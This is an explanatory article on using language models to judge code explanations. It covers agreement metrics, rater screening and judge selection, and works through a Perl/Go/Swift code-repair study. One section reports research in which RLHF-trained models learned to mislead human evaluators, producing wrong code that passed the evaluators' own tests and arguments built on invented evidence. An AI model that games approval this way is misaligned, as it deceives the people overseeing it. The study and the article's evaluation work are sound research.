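# Using a stronger language model to judge explanations of code when qualified human raters are scarce

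## What a model judge of code explanations is, and a study that needed one

A model judge is a language model that grades text written by another language model, called the generator. The method has spread through software research because models now write many explanations of code as well as code, and someone has to check that the explanations are right. An explanation here is any text that tells a reader what code does, why it fails or how to fix it. Researchers usually want a stronger judge, meaning one more capable than the generator, but a model can be more capable in general and still know no more than the generator about the programming language in question.

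*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of model judges in software engineering, describes the judge as a function. It takes the type of evaluation (one item alone, two side by side, or a longer list to rank), the criteria, the item itself and, optionally, a reference, which is a trusted answer for comparison. It returns a result such as a grade or a ranking, sometimes with a justification and suggestions for improvement. The reference is important even though it is optional, and for an explanation of a bug in a rarely used language there usually isn't one, because nobody has written it.

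### Why tests and word overlap fall short

Researchers who only want to grade code can use a simpler method, which is to run each program against test cases and count the passes. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes every test. If c of n attempts pass, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1, this equals c/n. He and colleagues point out that even this method takes labour, since someone has to write thorough tests and set up an environment to run them in.

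An explanation written in English can't be run like a program. The nearest substitute is to test the program that a model writes after its explanation, but this mixes the ability to diagnose a fault with the ability to fix it. The program may fail because of a clumsy edit even though the diagnosis was right, or pass by chance even though the diagnosis was wrong.

The traditional way to score a model's text is to count the words it shares with a reference text. The most common such score is BLEU, which was introduced in 2002 for machine translation and uses a reference written by a person. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the fraction of n-word runs in the model's text that also occur in the reference. It counts each run as a match no more often than the run appears in the reference. The final score combines the four fractions, often with a penalty for very short texts.

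Suppose the reference is "deletes the file from the folder". The summary "removes the file from the folder" shares five of its six words with the reference, so it scores 5/6 on single words. The summary "copies the file from the folder" gets the same score, and also ties on runs of two, three and four words, but it is wrong and would mislead any programmer who trusted it. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (Haque, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument with "add", "remove" and "delete". Its data also contain the opposite failure, in which "gracefully shutdown the application" and "exits the event" mean much the same thing but share only the word "the".

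Haque and colleagues then hired thirty professional Java programmers, with an average of 9.3 years of Java experience, to rate summaries of 210 Java methods. BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the programmers' ratings of how similar the machine's summary was to the reference, which put it near the bottom of the scores compared. SentenceBERT, which turns each sentence into a vector and compares the vectors, reached 0.82. A correlation of 0.72 is not bad, but BLEU is designed to measure similarity to a reference, and the programmers rated the human-written references as less accurate than the machine's summaries. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree that the summary is accurate) to 4 (strongly disagree), the references averaged about 3.05 and the machine's summaries about 2.64. A better measure of similarity would still compare summaries with these poor references.

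Other findings support this. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) describes earlier work by Roy and colleagues in which a difference of less than two points, on any of the scores they examined, did not reliably indicate how human raters judged code summaries. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) cites an experiment in which neither BLEU nor ROUGE, a related score, correlated with how well readers understood the code. Even so, 22 of the 29 studies reviewed in *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) still report at least one overlap score. Among the reviewed studies that compared overlap scores with human ratings, four found a weak match and three found that the two moved together.

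Model judges don't always do better than conventional scores. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), conventional scores beat every model judge on code summaries, although neither kind tracked human ratings well. An earlier version of the review by He and colleagues contrasts that result with an opposite one by Wu and colleagues, and attributes such conflicts to differences in data, prompts and model settings. Conventional scores measure overlap with a reference, and a diagnosis of a broken Perl program usually has none, so the choice is between a person, a model and no grade.

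### Where the method comes from

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the method "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Others had already tried it, but nobody had studied it systematically. Zheng and colleagues wanted to evaluate chat assistants, so they wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding and two kinds of general knowledge. Six models answered the questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and voted for the better one or for a tie, which produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, voted on the same pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times.

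They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters, one of each type being compared, give the same vote on a randomly chosen question. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, against 50% for random voting. Later papers constantly repeat the claim that a strong model matches people more than 80% of the time, which originated with this result. With ties left in, the figures for the first turn were 66% and 63%, against 33% for random voting. The 85% figure covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. It excludes the roughly one third in which someone called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were reordered, and these were presumably harder to judge. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

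For someone grading code explanations, the larger reservation is that only 10 of the 80 questions were about coding, and people voted for the answers they preferred. Preference is more or less all that matters for a travel blog post, but a reader can be pleased with a false explanation of a Swift compiler error.

Zheng and colleagues had evidence of their own on this. They took ten mathematics questions and had GPT-4 compare two models' answers in both orders, which made 20 trials. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. In one example it could solve the problem when the researchers posed it separately, and went astray only with the wrong answers in front of it. When they had GPT-4 write its own solution first and then put that solution in the prompt as a reference, failures fell to 3 in 20. They also tested for sensitivity to irrelevant features:

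- Given two similar answers from the same model, GPT-4 kept its verdict after a change of order only 65% of the time.
- Lists padded with rephrased copies of their own items fooled it in 8.7% of cases, against 91.3% for GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model.
- It gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, on data too thin to establish self-preference, a judge's tendency to grade its own or its family's text above its merit.

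Software researchers adopted the method quickly. A review by He and colleagues found one relevant publication from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from the first eight months of 2025. Most of these papers are about judging code, with 27 listed on generated programs, eight on code summaries and only one on explanations of security vulnerabilities. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) calls the method "promising but fragile" for code, and in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) even the best judge often misjudged the quality of summaries.

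### A study of code repair in Perl, Go and Swift

Wong, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) needed a judge for their study, *Investigating the Transferability of Code Repair for Low-Resource Programming Languages*. They studied how small models fix their own broken programs, and whether help from a larger model works as well for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones. Low-resource languages make up little of a model's training data. The

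study's low-resource languages were Perl, Go and Swift, and its high-resource languages were Python, JavaScript and Java. Python makes up 15.12% of the training data of one code model, DeepSeek-Coder, and Java makes up 18.63%, while Go makes up 0.32% and Perl 0.1%.

The repair loop starts when a model receives a programming problem and writes a solution. The researchers run the tests and collect the error message from any solution that fails. A repair model then receives the problem, the failed code and the error, and the loop produces a rationale, which explains what went wrong and how to fix it, followed by a new version of the code. If the new code also fails, the loop repeats, for up to four rounds of repair.

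Wong and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and three much smaller models of about seven billion parameters each (CodeLlama-7b-Instruct, CodeLlama-7b and Mistral-7b) as students. They compared two ways of passing on the teacher's skill. In the rationale-only arm, GPT-3.5-Turbo writes the rationale, and an untrained student reads it in its prompt and writes the code. In the rationale-plus-code arm, the student first trains on the teacher's repairs, then writes both the rationale and the code without the teacher.

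The training sets were small, around 400 examples per language. To build them, the researchers started from 800 problems, let the student try each one until it failed, and let the teacher try up to 20 repairs until one passed the tests. They filtered only on whether the code passed and didn't check the rationale that came with it, so a false diagnosis followed by a working program could enter the training data.

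Both arms helped. On HumanEval, a set of about 160 problems with versions in all six languages, CodeLlama-7b-Instruct started with a pass@1 of 0.220 in Perl. After four rounds, it scored 0.360 with the teacher's rationales and 0.439 after training on rationales and code. Swift rose from 0.175 to 0.368 and 0.428, and Go from 0.203 to 0.389 and 0.432. In the common languages, the two arms scored about the same, with 0.560 and 0.580 in Python, 0.499 and 0.495 in JavaScript, and 0.464 and 0.457 in Java.

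Wong and colleagues suspected that it would matter only for the rarer languages because a student model may diagnose an error correctly and still not know enough Perl to fix it. Earlier researchers had suggested a different obstacle to repair, that weak models cannot diagnose errors. Test results alone cannot distinguish between these two obstacles, since the program fails either way, so someone has to read the rationales and judge which were good.

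They write that they would have preferred human evaluation, but they did not attempt it because it is hard to recruit crowd workers who know languages like Perl and Swift well and can also solve HumanEval problems. They chose GPT-4 because the rationales came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and they wanted a more advanced and reliable model to assess them. They cite Zheng and colleagues to support this choice, but that evidence comes from chat questions. The rationales did come from GPT-3.5-Turbo in the rationale-only arm, but in the other arm the text came from the student models, which had learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 was generally stronger than both GPT-3.5-Turbo and the students, but the paper offers no evidence on whether it was better at judging diagnoses of Perl, Go or Swift.

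The judging prompt is four sentences long, followed by slots for the problem and failed code, the error message and the rationale. It describes these inputs and gives a one-sentence criterion: "If the rationale provides enough detail to fix the code, output 'Good'." Otherwise, GPT-4 should output "Bad". In He and colleagues' terms, GPT-4 judges one item alone, without a reference, and returns only a grade. In the body of the paper, Wong and colleagues describe a good rationale as both accurate and detailed, but the prompt they printed doesn't mention accuracy.

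GPT-4 graded every HumanEval rationale from the first round of repair. The paper does not give the number of rationales, but five attempts at about 160 problems, with roughly a fifth passing at the outset, would leave a little over 600 per low-resource language for one student model. The table below gives the published results as percentages of all cases in each row. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

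| Languages and arm | Good rationale, code passes | Good rationale, code fails | Bad rationale, code passes | Bad rationale, code fails | Pass rate when rationale is good | Pass rate when rationale is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource, rationale only | 9.5 | 81.6 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Low-resource, rationale plus code | 15.4 | 71.2 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 17.8 | 7.5 |
| High-resource, rationale only | 14.1 | 75.9 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 7.0 |
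| High-resource, rationale plus code | 14.1 | 63.9 | 2.3 | 19.7 | 18.1 | 10.5 |

The second obstacle looks real on these figures. GPT-4 rated 91.1% of the teacher's rationales in Perl, Go and Swift as good, but only 10.0% of the repairs with those rationales passed.

Wong and colleagues say that a good rationale leads to passing code 9.5% of the time in the low-resource languages, but 9.5% is the share of all cases that had both a good rationale and passing code. The rate among good rationales is 9.5/91.1, or about 10.4%. The same error has a larger effect on their comparison of the two arms. They report equal rates of 14.1% in the common languages and a rise from 9.5% to 15.4% in the low-resource ones. With the right denominators, the rate rises from 15.7% to 18.1% in the common languages, a gain of 2.4 points, and from 10.4% to 17.8% in the low-resource languages, a gain of 7.4 points.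 Training on code still helps more in the low-resource languages, but the two arms are not equal in the common ones.

The paper also describes the correlation between rationale quality and code correctness as weak, but doesn't report a coefficient. The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, works out to between 0.05 and 0.10 in all four rows, which is weak. Code still passed about twice as often after a rationale that GPT-4 rated good as after one it rated bad, so the verdicts carried some information.

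All of this depends on GPT-4's verdicts, and Wong and colleagues report no check of those verdicts against human judgments. They give no expert labels, meaning grades from someone qualified in the language and the task, for even a small sample of rationales. They do not say which version of GPT-4 they used or list the judge among their limitations. A judge that accepted too many bad rationales would make good rationales look less useful than they are.

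An example from their appendix suggests that the worry is practical. A Swift function fails to compile because it tries to change its own parameter, n, which Swift treats as a constant. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rationale is that the parameter should be declared with `var` instead of `let`. Wong and colleagues call this rationale "stellar" and blame the student for leaving the code unchanged. But Swift has not allowed `var` parameters since version 3, released in 2016, so a student that followed the advice would have got another compiler error. The trained student's rationale, which they present as the weaker of the two, was to make a mutable copy of n, which is the correct fix. The paper does not give GPT-4's verdict on this pair, but the example shows how easily educated readers can accept a fluent but wrong diagnosis in a less familiar language, and a judge could make the same mistake.

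### Measuring agreement with an expert

To check a model judge, experts first label some of the explanations it graded. For example, an expert and the judge might each sort the same 100 explanations into good and bad.

| | Judge: good | Judge: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: good | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Expert: bad | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two give the same grade, here 86 plus 4 out of 100, or 90%. That is less impressive than it sounds. The expert approved 90 of the explanations, so a judge that called all of them good without reading them would also score 90%.

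Cohen's kappa corrects for this by accounting for chance agreement, which is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own proportion of good and bad grades but assigned them at random. In the example, both would say "good" with probability 0.90 × 0.92 and both "bad" with probability 0.10 × 0.08, which adds up to 0.836. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement, which is exactly what the judge that approves everything gets.

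Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, calculated as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The chance disagreement is the probability that two grades drawn from both raters' pooled grades would differ. Here the pool has 182 good grades and 18 bad ones, so that probability is 16.5%, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.165, again about 0.39. Researchers tend to choose alpha when they have more than two raters, when some raters skipped some items, or when the grades form a scale on which small disagreements should count less than large ones.

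Neither measure shows which way the judge errs, which takes two separate rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly good explanations that the judge calls good, here 86 of 90, or 96%. Specificity is the share of truly bad explanations that it calls bad, here 4 of 10, or 40%. This judge rarely rejects good explanations, but it accepts most of the bad ones. Its rejections are also unreliable, since half of the eight explanations it rejected were good.

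Raw agreement is also hard to compare across studies because it depends on the share of bad explanations as well as on the two rates. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded a set in which half the explanations were bad, raw agreement would drop from 90% to about 68%. In the study by Wong and colleagues, GPT-4 graded between 78% and 91% of rationales as good. If the set was that unbalanced, high raw agreement would have been weak evidence that GPT-4 could identify bad rationales.

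When grades are on a scale, such as 1 to 5, many papers report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's rho does the same for their ranks, and Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two raters order alike minus the share they order differently. All three run from −1 to 1 and ignore a constant offset. A judge that gave every explanation one point more than the expert did would have a perfect correlation and a raw agreement of zero. Such a judge might be fine for choosing the better of two generators, but it would badly overstate how many explanations were good enough to use.

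Whichever measure a researcher picks, the expert ratings are also open to some doubt. When Haque and colleagues paired up their thirty professional programmers, the two in a pair gave the same summary the same rating on a four-point scale only about 45% of the time. They chose not to report kappa or alpha, which they call "very controversial", and averaged the ratings because they held that disagreement between raters often reflects a real difference of opinion. That view is reasonable when the question is whether a summary leaves out something important, but much less so when it is a question of fact, such as whether Swift allows a `var` parameter.

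## Deciding whether human raters can do the job

A person who grades an explanation of code has to understand the subject of its claims. Grading a diagnosis of a Swift compiler error requires knowing the rules of Swift. Grading an account of why a program runs too slowly requires knowing algorithms, and the language hardly matters. For a crash inside a library, the grader has to know that library, often in a particular version. For a security flaw, the grader has to be able to tell whether an attacker could reach the faulty line. Many explanations require two of these kinds of knowledge at once, which is why Wong and colleagues gave up on crowd workers.

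Before giving up on human raters, a researcher can measure whether the available people know enough to judge the explanations. Asking how long they have been programming is a poor way to find out, though it is the easiest.

### Testing raters instead of asking about experience

In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) built a short test to sort crowd workers by their skill at debugging Python. They wrote 56 multiple-choice questions, seven on each of eight themes, such as reading code, understanding error messages, locating a fault and choosing a repair. Sixty people completed a pilot, each answering two questions from every theme. Moraru and colleagues then chose eight questions for the main study based on difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the share of people who get a question right, and discrimination is the correlation between getting that question right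 and the total score. If strong and weak candidates do equally well on a question, its discrimination is near zero and it is useless for sorting them.

In the pilot, scores correlated at 0.28 with years of Python experience and 0.06 with years of general programming experience. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.35, with people's own guesses at how many questions they had got right.

The main study recruited 103 workers through Prolific, a site for hiring research participants, and had each try to fix one broken program. Test scores correlated with success at 0.37. Based on the published counts, about 80% of the higher-skill group fixed the bug, compared with about 47% of the lower-skill group. Prolific had already screened all 103 workers for Python experience, but 38 were still in the lower-skill group.

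The test is imprecise. Each question had only about 17 answers in the pilot, and three of the final eight did not discriminate to a statistically significant degree. Moraru and colleagues kept those three because their themes would otherwise have been thinly covered. For middling scores of 4 or 5, they assigned the group by years of Python experience, even though the pilot had shown that to be a weak indicator. They also never validated the test at scale. The test predicts whether someone can fix a bug, which is a related but different skill from noticing that an explanation is wrong.

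### How well programmers spot a wrong claim

The closest evidence on that second skill is discouraging. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a model. An assertion is a line of code that checks that something is true and raises an error if it isn't. These assertions described a function's result, so each was somewhat like a one-sentence explanation of what the function does, but precise enough for the researchers to establish whether it was right.

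The study used 26 functions from HumanEval, each paired with one correct and one incorrect assertion. Some assertions came with an English comment that was accurate, too strict, too loose or wrong. Each participant saw ten cases and said whether the assertion described the function correctly. About two-thirds of the participants were professional developers.

The human raters recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so a researcher could not have improved accuracy by keeping only the confident grades. Programming experience, Python expertise and practice at writing assertions did not predict accuracy either.

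The worst case was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion kept the repeats, so it rejected the right answer whenever the first list contained the same shared number twice. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion spent 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who missed one. This is a reason to pay raters by the hour rather than by the item.

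Suppose that 10% of the explanations in a study are bad and that raters grade them as accurately as these programmers graded assertions. The raters would reject about 28 of every 100 explanations, and only about five of those 28 would be bad. Kaufman and Murali expect people to do worse on longer code than on HumanEval's short functions.

Raters look much better in *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025). BigCodeArena is a public website where people ask for a program, watch two models' attempts run, and vote for the better one. To check the votes, the researchers picked 470 sessions at random and had two experts vote again without seeing the original votes. Both experts had more than five years' experience in the languages and frameworks involved, and they had ten minutes per session. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time (kappa 0.61 and 0.72), and with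 each other 83.2% of the time (kappa 0.67). The original voters, some of whom were volunteer experts, therefore agreed with each expert about as often as the other expert did.

The experts had an easier task than grading an explanation because they could run the programs and try them out, and they only had to say which they preferred. They didn't have to decide whether a sentence about the code was true. When Zhuo and colleagues looked into the remaining disagreements, they mostly found pairs in which both programs worked and the experts had interacted with them differently.

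### When the model has learned what raters miss

Human raters face a further problem if the generator was rewarded in training for winning human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a model towards answers that people approve of. In a pilot, people checking a program mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The researchers then trained a small code model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

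Ten students with Python experience judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests. The model hardly got better at the problems, but the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests of their own, so they hadn't become careless. Those programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote.

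A parallel experiment is closer to grading explanations. The model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. After the model was trained on a reward that imitated human judgments, evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. Some of the trained model's arguments relied on invented evidence that the evaluators found convincing.

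The programming result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024 is very different from the generators of 2026. But Kaufman and Murali's later results suggest that raters are vulnerable even without such deliberate training, because the assertions in their study came from ordinary OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. It therefore helps to know how the generator was trained before trusting quick human approval of its text.

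### Options short of a model judge

Paying a few experts to grade a small sample can produce meaningful grades. In *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026), models wrote editorials, which explain how to solve a programming-contest problem, before writing the code. A medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics graded 22 editorials without knowing which model wrote them. Of the 15 graded correct, 12 led to programs that passed every test, while none of the seven graded incorrect did.

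Hadhoud and colleagues say that annotation at this level can take several hours and that very few people are qualified to do it, so they had one expert annotate one contest and used a model judge for the rest. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had a trusted editorial for each problem as a reference. It agreed with the expert on whether an editorial was correct in 18 of 22 cases (81.8%, kappa 0.61), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 93%. It agreed with the expert on how serious the errors were in only three of seven cases.

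Researchers often need fewer expert grades than they suppose. Wong and colleagues' central claim was that most of the rationales were good even though most of the repairs failed. If an expert had graded 100 randomly chosen Perl rationales and approved 91, the true share would probably lie between 84% and 95%, which is enough to support the claim. Grading them at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. This sample wouldn't show which of the other rationales were bad, but the claim didn't depend on knowing that.

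**Screened crowd workers** are cheap by comparison; Moraru and colleagues paid £9 an hour. The screening test should resemble the job. A researcher could give each candidate ten good explanations and ten wrong ones, and require at least eight right in each group. A rater who catches 49% of wrong explanations would reach eight in that group only about 5% of the time, while one who catches 90% would do so 93% of the time. The good explanations screen out people who reject everything. An expert may have to supply the correct grades for the test, although running the code can settle many of them.

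Hiring more raters doesn't replace screening. If three raters with the average rates from the assertion study voted independently, the majority would approve 83% of correct assertions but catch only about 49% of incorrect ones. In practice, raters also miss the same errors. Nine in ten people missed the error about repeated elements, so a larger panel would have been even more likely to miss it. A newer risk is that workers will paste the task into a chatbot and return its verdict, leaving the researcher with a model judge without knowing which model it is. Moraru and colleagues blocked copying and pasting and logged when workers left the browser window.

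**Non-experts with an official answer.** In *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered questions about Korean fire-safety law that the National Fire Agency had already answered in public. Two of the paper's authors marked its answers right or wrong, using the official answer and the relevant statutes. They argue that these materials made specialist legal knowledge unnecessary. Their kappa was 0.88, higher than that of the two programming experts on BigCodeArena.

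That figure shows that the two were consistent with each other, but not that a fire-safety lawyer would have agreed with them, because Chae and colleagues did not ask one. The method is weakest where an answer goes beyond the official one. GPT-4o, acting as judge, agreed with the human marks 88.3% of the time, and in nearly all the disagreements it rejected an answer that the people accepted. Typically the official answer was short and the model's answer added detail, so someone had to know whether that detail was true.

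Raters can check explanations against official answers for contest problems with published editorials and for old bugs whose fixes the developers explained. For a new bug, a compiler can provide part of that check. The repair study includes advice to declare a Swift parameter with `var`, which someone who had never written Swift could have rejected by trying to compile the code.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out bugs to human reviewers. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Wen and colleagues objected that most work on this kind of help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

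The assertion study gives another reason for caution, because comments in English did not make the programmers more accurate, even when the comments were right. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked made them less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment. A critic is therefore more likely to help if it names a specific fault that the rater can check, such as an input on which the explanation fails. Human grades that a critic has influenced are no longer independent evidence for checking a model judge, especially if the judge and the critic are from the same model family.

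### A decision procedure

1. List the claims that the explanations make and what a rater must know to check each one. Wherever running the code would settle a claim, plan to let raters run it.
2. Find one or two people who clearly have that knowledge, and have them grade a small batch, recording how long it takes.
3. If the study only needs an overall share of good explanations, pay these experts to grade a random sample of about 100 and stop there.
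4. If every explanation needs a grade, test other candidates on a mixture of good and wrong explanations. Use people if enough of them pass and the budget covers their hours.
5. If too few pass but official answers exist, give non-experts those answers and send anything the answers don't cover to an expert.
6. Otherwise use a model judge, and keep the experts' remaining hours for checking it.

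## Choosing a judge that is stronger where it matters

Researchers who use a model as a judge usually pick the most capable one they can get, as Wong and colleagues did when they chose GPT-4 to grade text from GPT-3.5-Turbo and its student models. They expect a more capable model to grade better, which depends on three assumptions. The judge's general advantage must extend to the language and task at hand. A model that is better at solving a problem must also be better at grading other models' attempts. And the judge must not share the generator's mistakes, since it would then approve them.

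### Does a general lead extend to the task?

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had the same models answer questions and grade answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the set that Zheng and colleagues wrote for chat assistants. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses correct, incorrect or unsure. A response with any error counted as incorrect.

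GPT-4o got 68.1% correct on finance, against 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, but Llama led by 85.0% to 75.0% on mathematics and reasoning. The second gap is only four questions and could be luck, but GPT-4o's 22-point finance lead clearly didn't carry over. Any general ranking is likely to have the same problem for a researcher grading explanations of Perl or Swift, because most coding benchmarks test mainly Python.

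The choice of judge made a large difference in one security study. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) needed a judge to decide whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, had found the real cause of a flaw in C or C++ code. They gave three candidates the true description of each flaw and checked their verdicts on 400 responses by hand. GPT-OSS-120B made one mistake, GPT-OSS-20B made five, and GPT-4.1 mini made 59. All 59 were false approvals, mostly of responses that named the right kind of flaw, or a similar one, but explained it wrongly.

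Because correct responses were very rare, a judge with an error rate of 15% could greatly overstate the success rate. The published percentages imply that only about 15 of 400 sampled responses from the same small model identified the true cause. A judge that approved those 15 and 59 incorrect ones would give a success rate of 18.5% when the real one was under 4%.

Li and colleagues conclude that a judge needs security expertise. They may be right, but they did not measure the judges' expertise separately. They also ran each judge that had reasoning settings at the highest one. GPT-4.1 mini is not a reasoning model, so it may have done worse as much from a lack of reasoning as from a lack of security knowledge. *Evaluating LLM Judges in Cybersecurity Script Analysis*, presented at ICLR 2026, also compares judges on security material. Its dataset has expert-curated summaries of more than 1,000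 clean and malicious scripts. The judges used these summaries as references, and people then assessed the judges' evaluations.

### Does skill at solving bring skill at grading?

Krumdick and colleagues split each judge's verdicts by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The table shows Cohen's kappa with the human annotators for three of the five judges, each grading one response at a time.

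| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, all three judges were close to chance when grading questions they had answered wrongly themselves. When GPT-4o had an expert's answer to compare with, its kappa on those questions rose from 0.16 to 0.81, so its poor grading came mainly from not having the right answer rather than from the questions being hard to grade.

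A weak judge with references can also grade better than a strong one without them. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is far smaller than Llama 3.3 70B and answered only 46.3% of the finance questions correctly, graded better with expert references than GPT-4o did without them. The rows of the table cover different questions for different judges, but Krumdick and colleagues report the same result when Qwen and GPT-4o graded the same responses.

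A model can write the reference, as long as somebody has checked it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.46 with no reference. With deliberately wrong references, it fell to 0.21. Unchecked references are therefore a danger, and 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or badly reasoned.

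Anyone grading explanations of bugs can do part of the checking by running the tests. A candidate judge can write its own repair, and if the repaired program passes, the researcher can show it to the judge as a reference. The reference won't settle every claim in a diagnosis, but it would at least show the judge, for example, that a Swift function needed a mutable copy of its parameter.

Once the judge has a good reference, its size seems to matter much less. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with human annotators on 1,994 answers to questions about documents, each graded against a reference. Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation with the annotators, at 0.880, ahead of the larger Llama 3.1 405B at 0.862. GPT-5-chat came 33rd with 0.809, just below a four-billion-parameter Qwen model at 0.818. These differences are small, and comparing an answer with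 a reference is easier than diagnosing a bug. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* found that smaller judges performed poorly on code.

#### Why solving ability is not enough

Across models, accuracy at solving a task and accuracy at grading answers to it seem strongly linked. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven judges on mathematics, factual questions and short Python programs. Each judge chose between its own answer and another model's, in cases where exactly one was correct. Accuracy at choosing the correct answer correlated with accuracy at the task at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on facts and 0.90 on code.

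However, the design exaggerates the link. One answer in every pair was the judge's own, so a judge that always chose its own answer would score higher the better it was at the task, even if it had no skill at grading.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided this by having eleven judges grade single answers from other models. They found that better solvers tended to be better graders. Their results for individual questions are harder to interpret, because a question that the judge can answer is usually one that the other model can answer too, and judges are inclined to call answers correct. The judges may therefore look accurate on questions they can solve merely because most of the answers to those questions are correct.

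To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. Let G record whether the judge solved the question, J whether it graded the other model's answer correctly, and A whether that answer was correct. If r is the ordinary correlation between two of these, then

partial r(G, J) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)].

The result measures how closely solving and grading are related after controlling for whether the graded answer is correct. It was below 0.3 for 25 of the 33 reported combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. Even on questions they had answered correctly themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 were only about 60% accurate at grading wrong answers. On average, the share of answers the judges called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

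When Lin and colleagues put the judge's own answer in the prompt as a reference, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. In effect, the judge then relied on its own knowledge, including its errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than half the questions correctly. Krumdick and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o's own answers helped when they were right but not when they were wrong.

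None of these tasks involved explaining code, but the results are reasonably consistent. A judge that can't do a task is unlikely to grade it well without help, so testing whether judges can do the task is useful for ruling some out. The test is much less useful for choosing among those that pass, because they may still accept wrong answers.

### Does the judge share the generator's mistakes?

Suppose that 20 of 100 explanations contain an error about Swift. A judge that gets a fifth of such points wrong, and whose errors are independent of the generator's, would make the same error in about four of the 20 cases. A judge that learned the same errors from the same web pages could approve all 20, even if its overall error rate were no higher.

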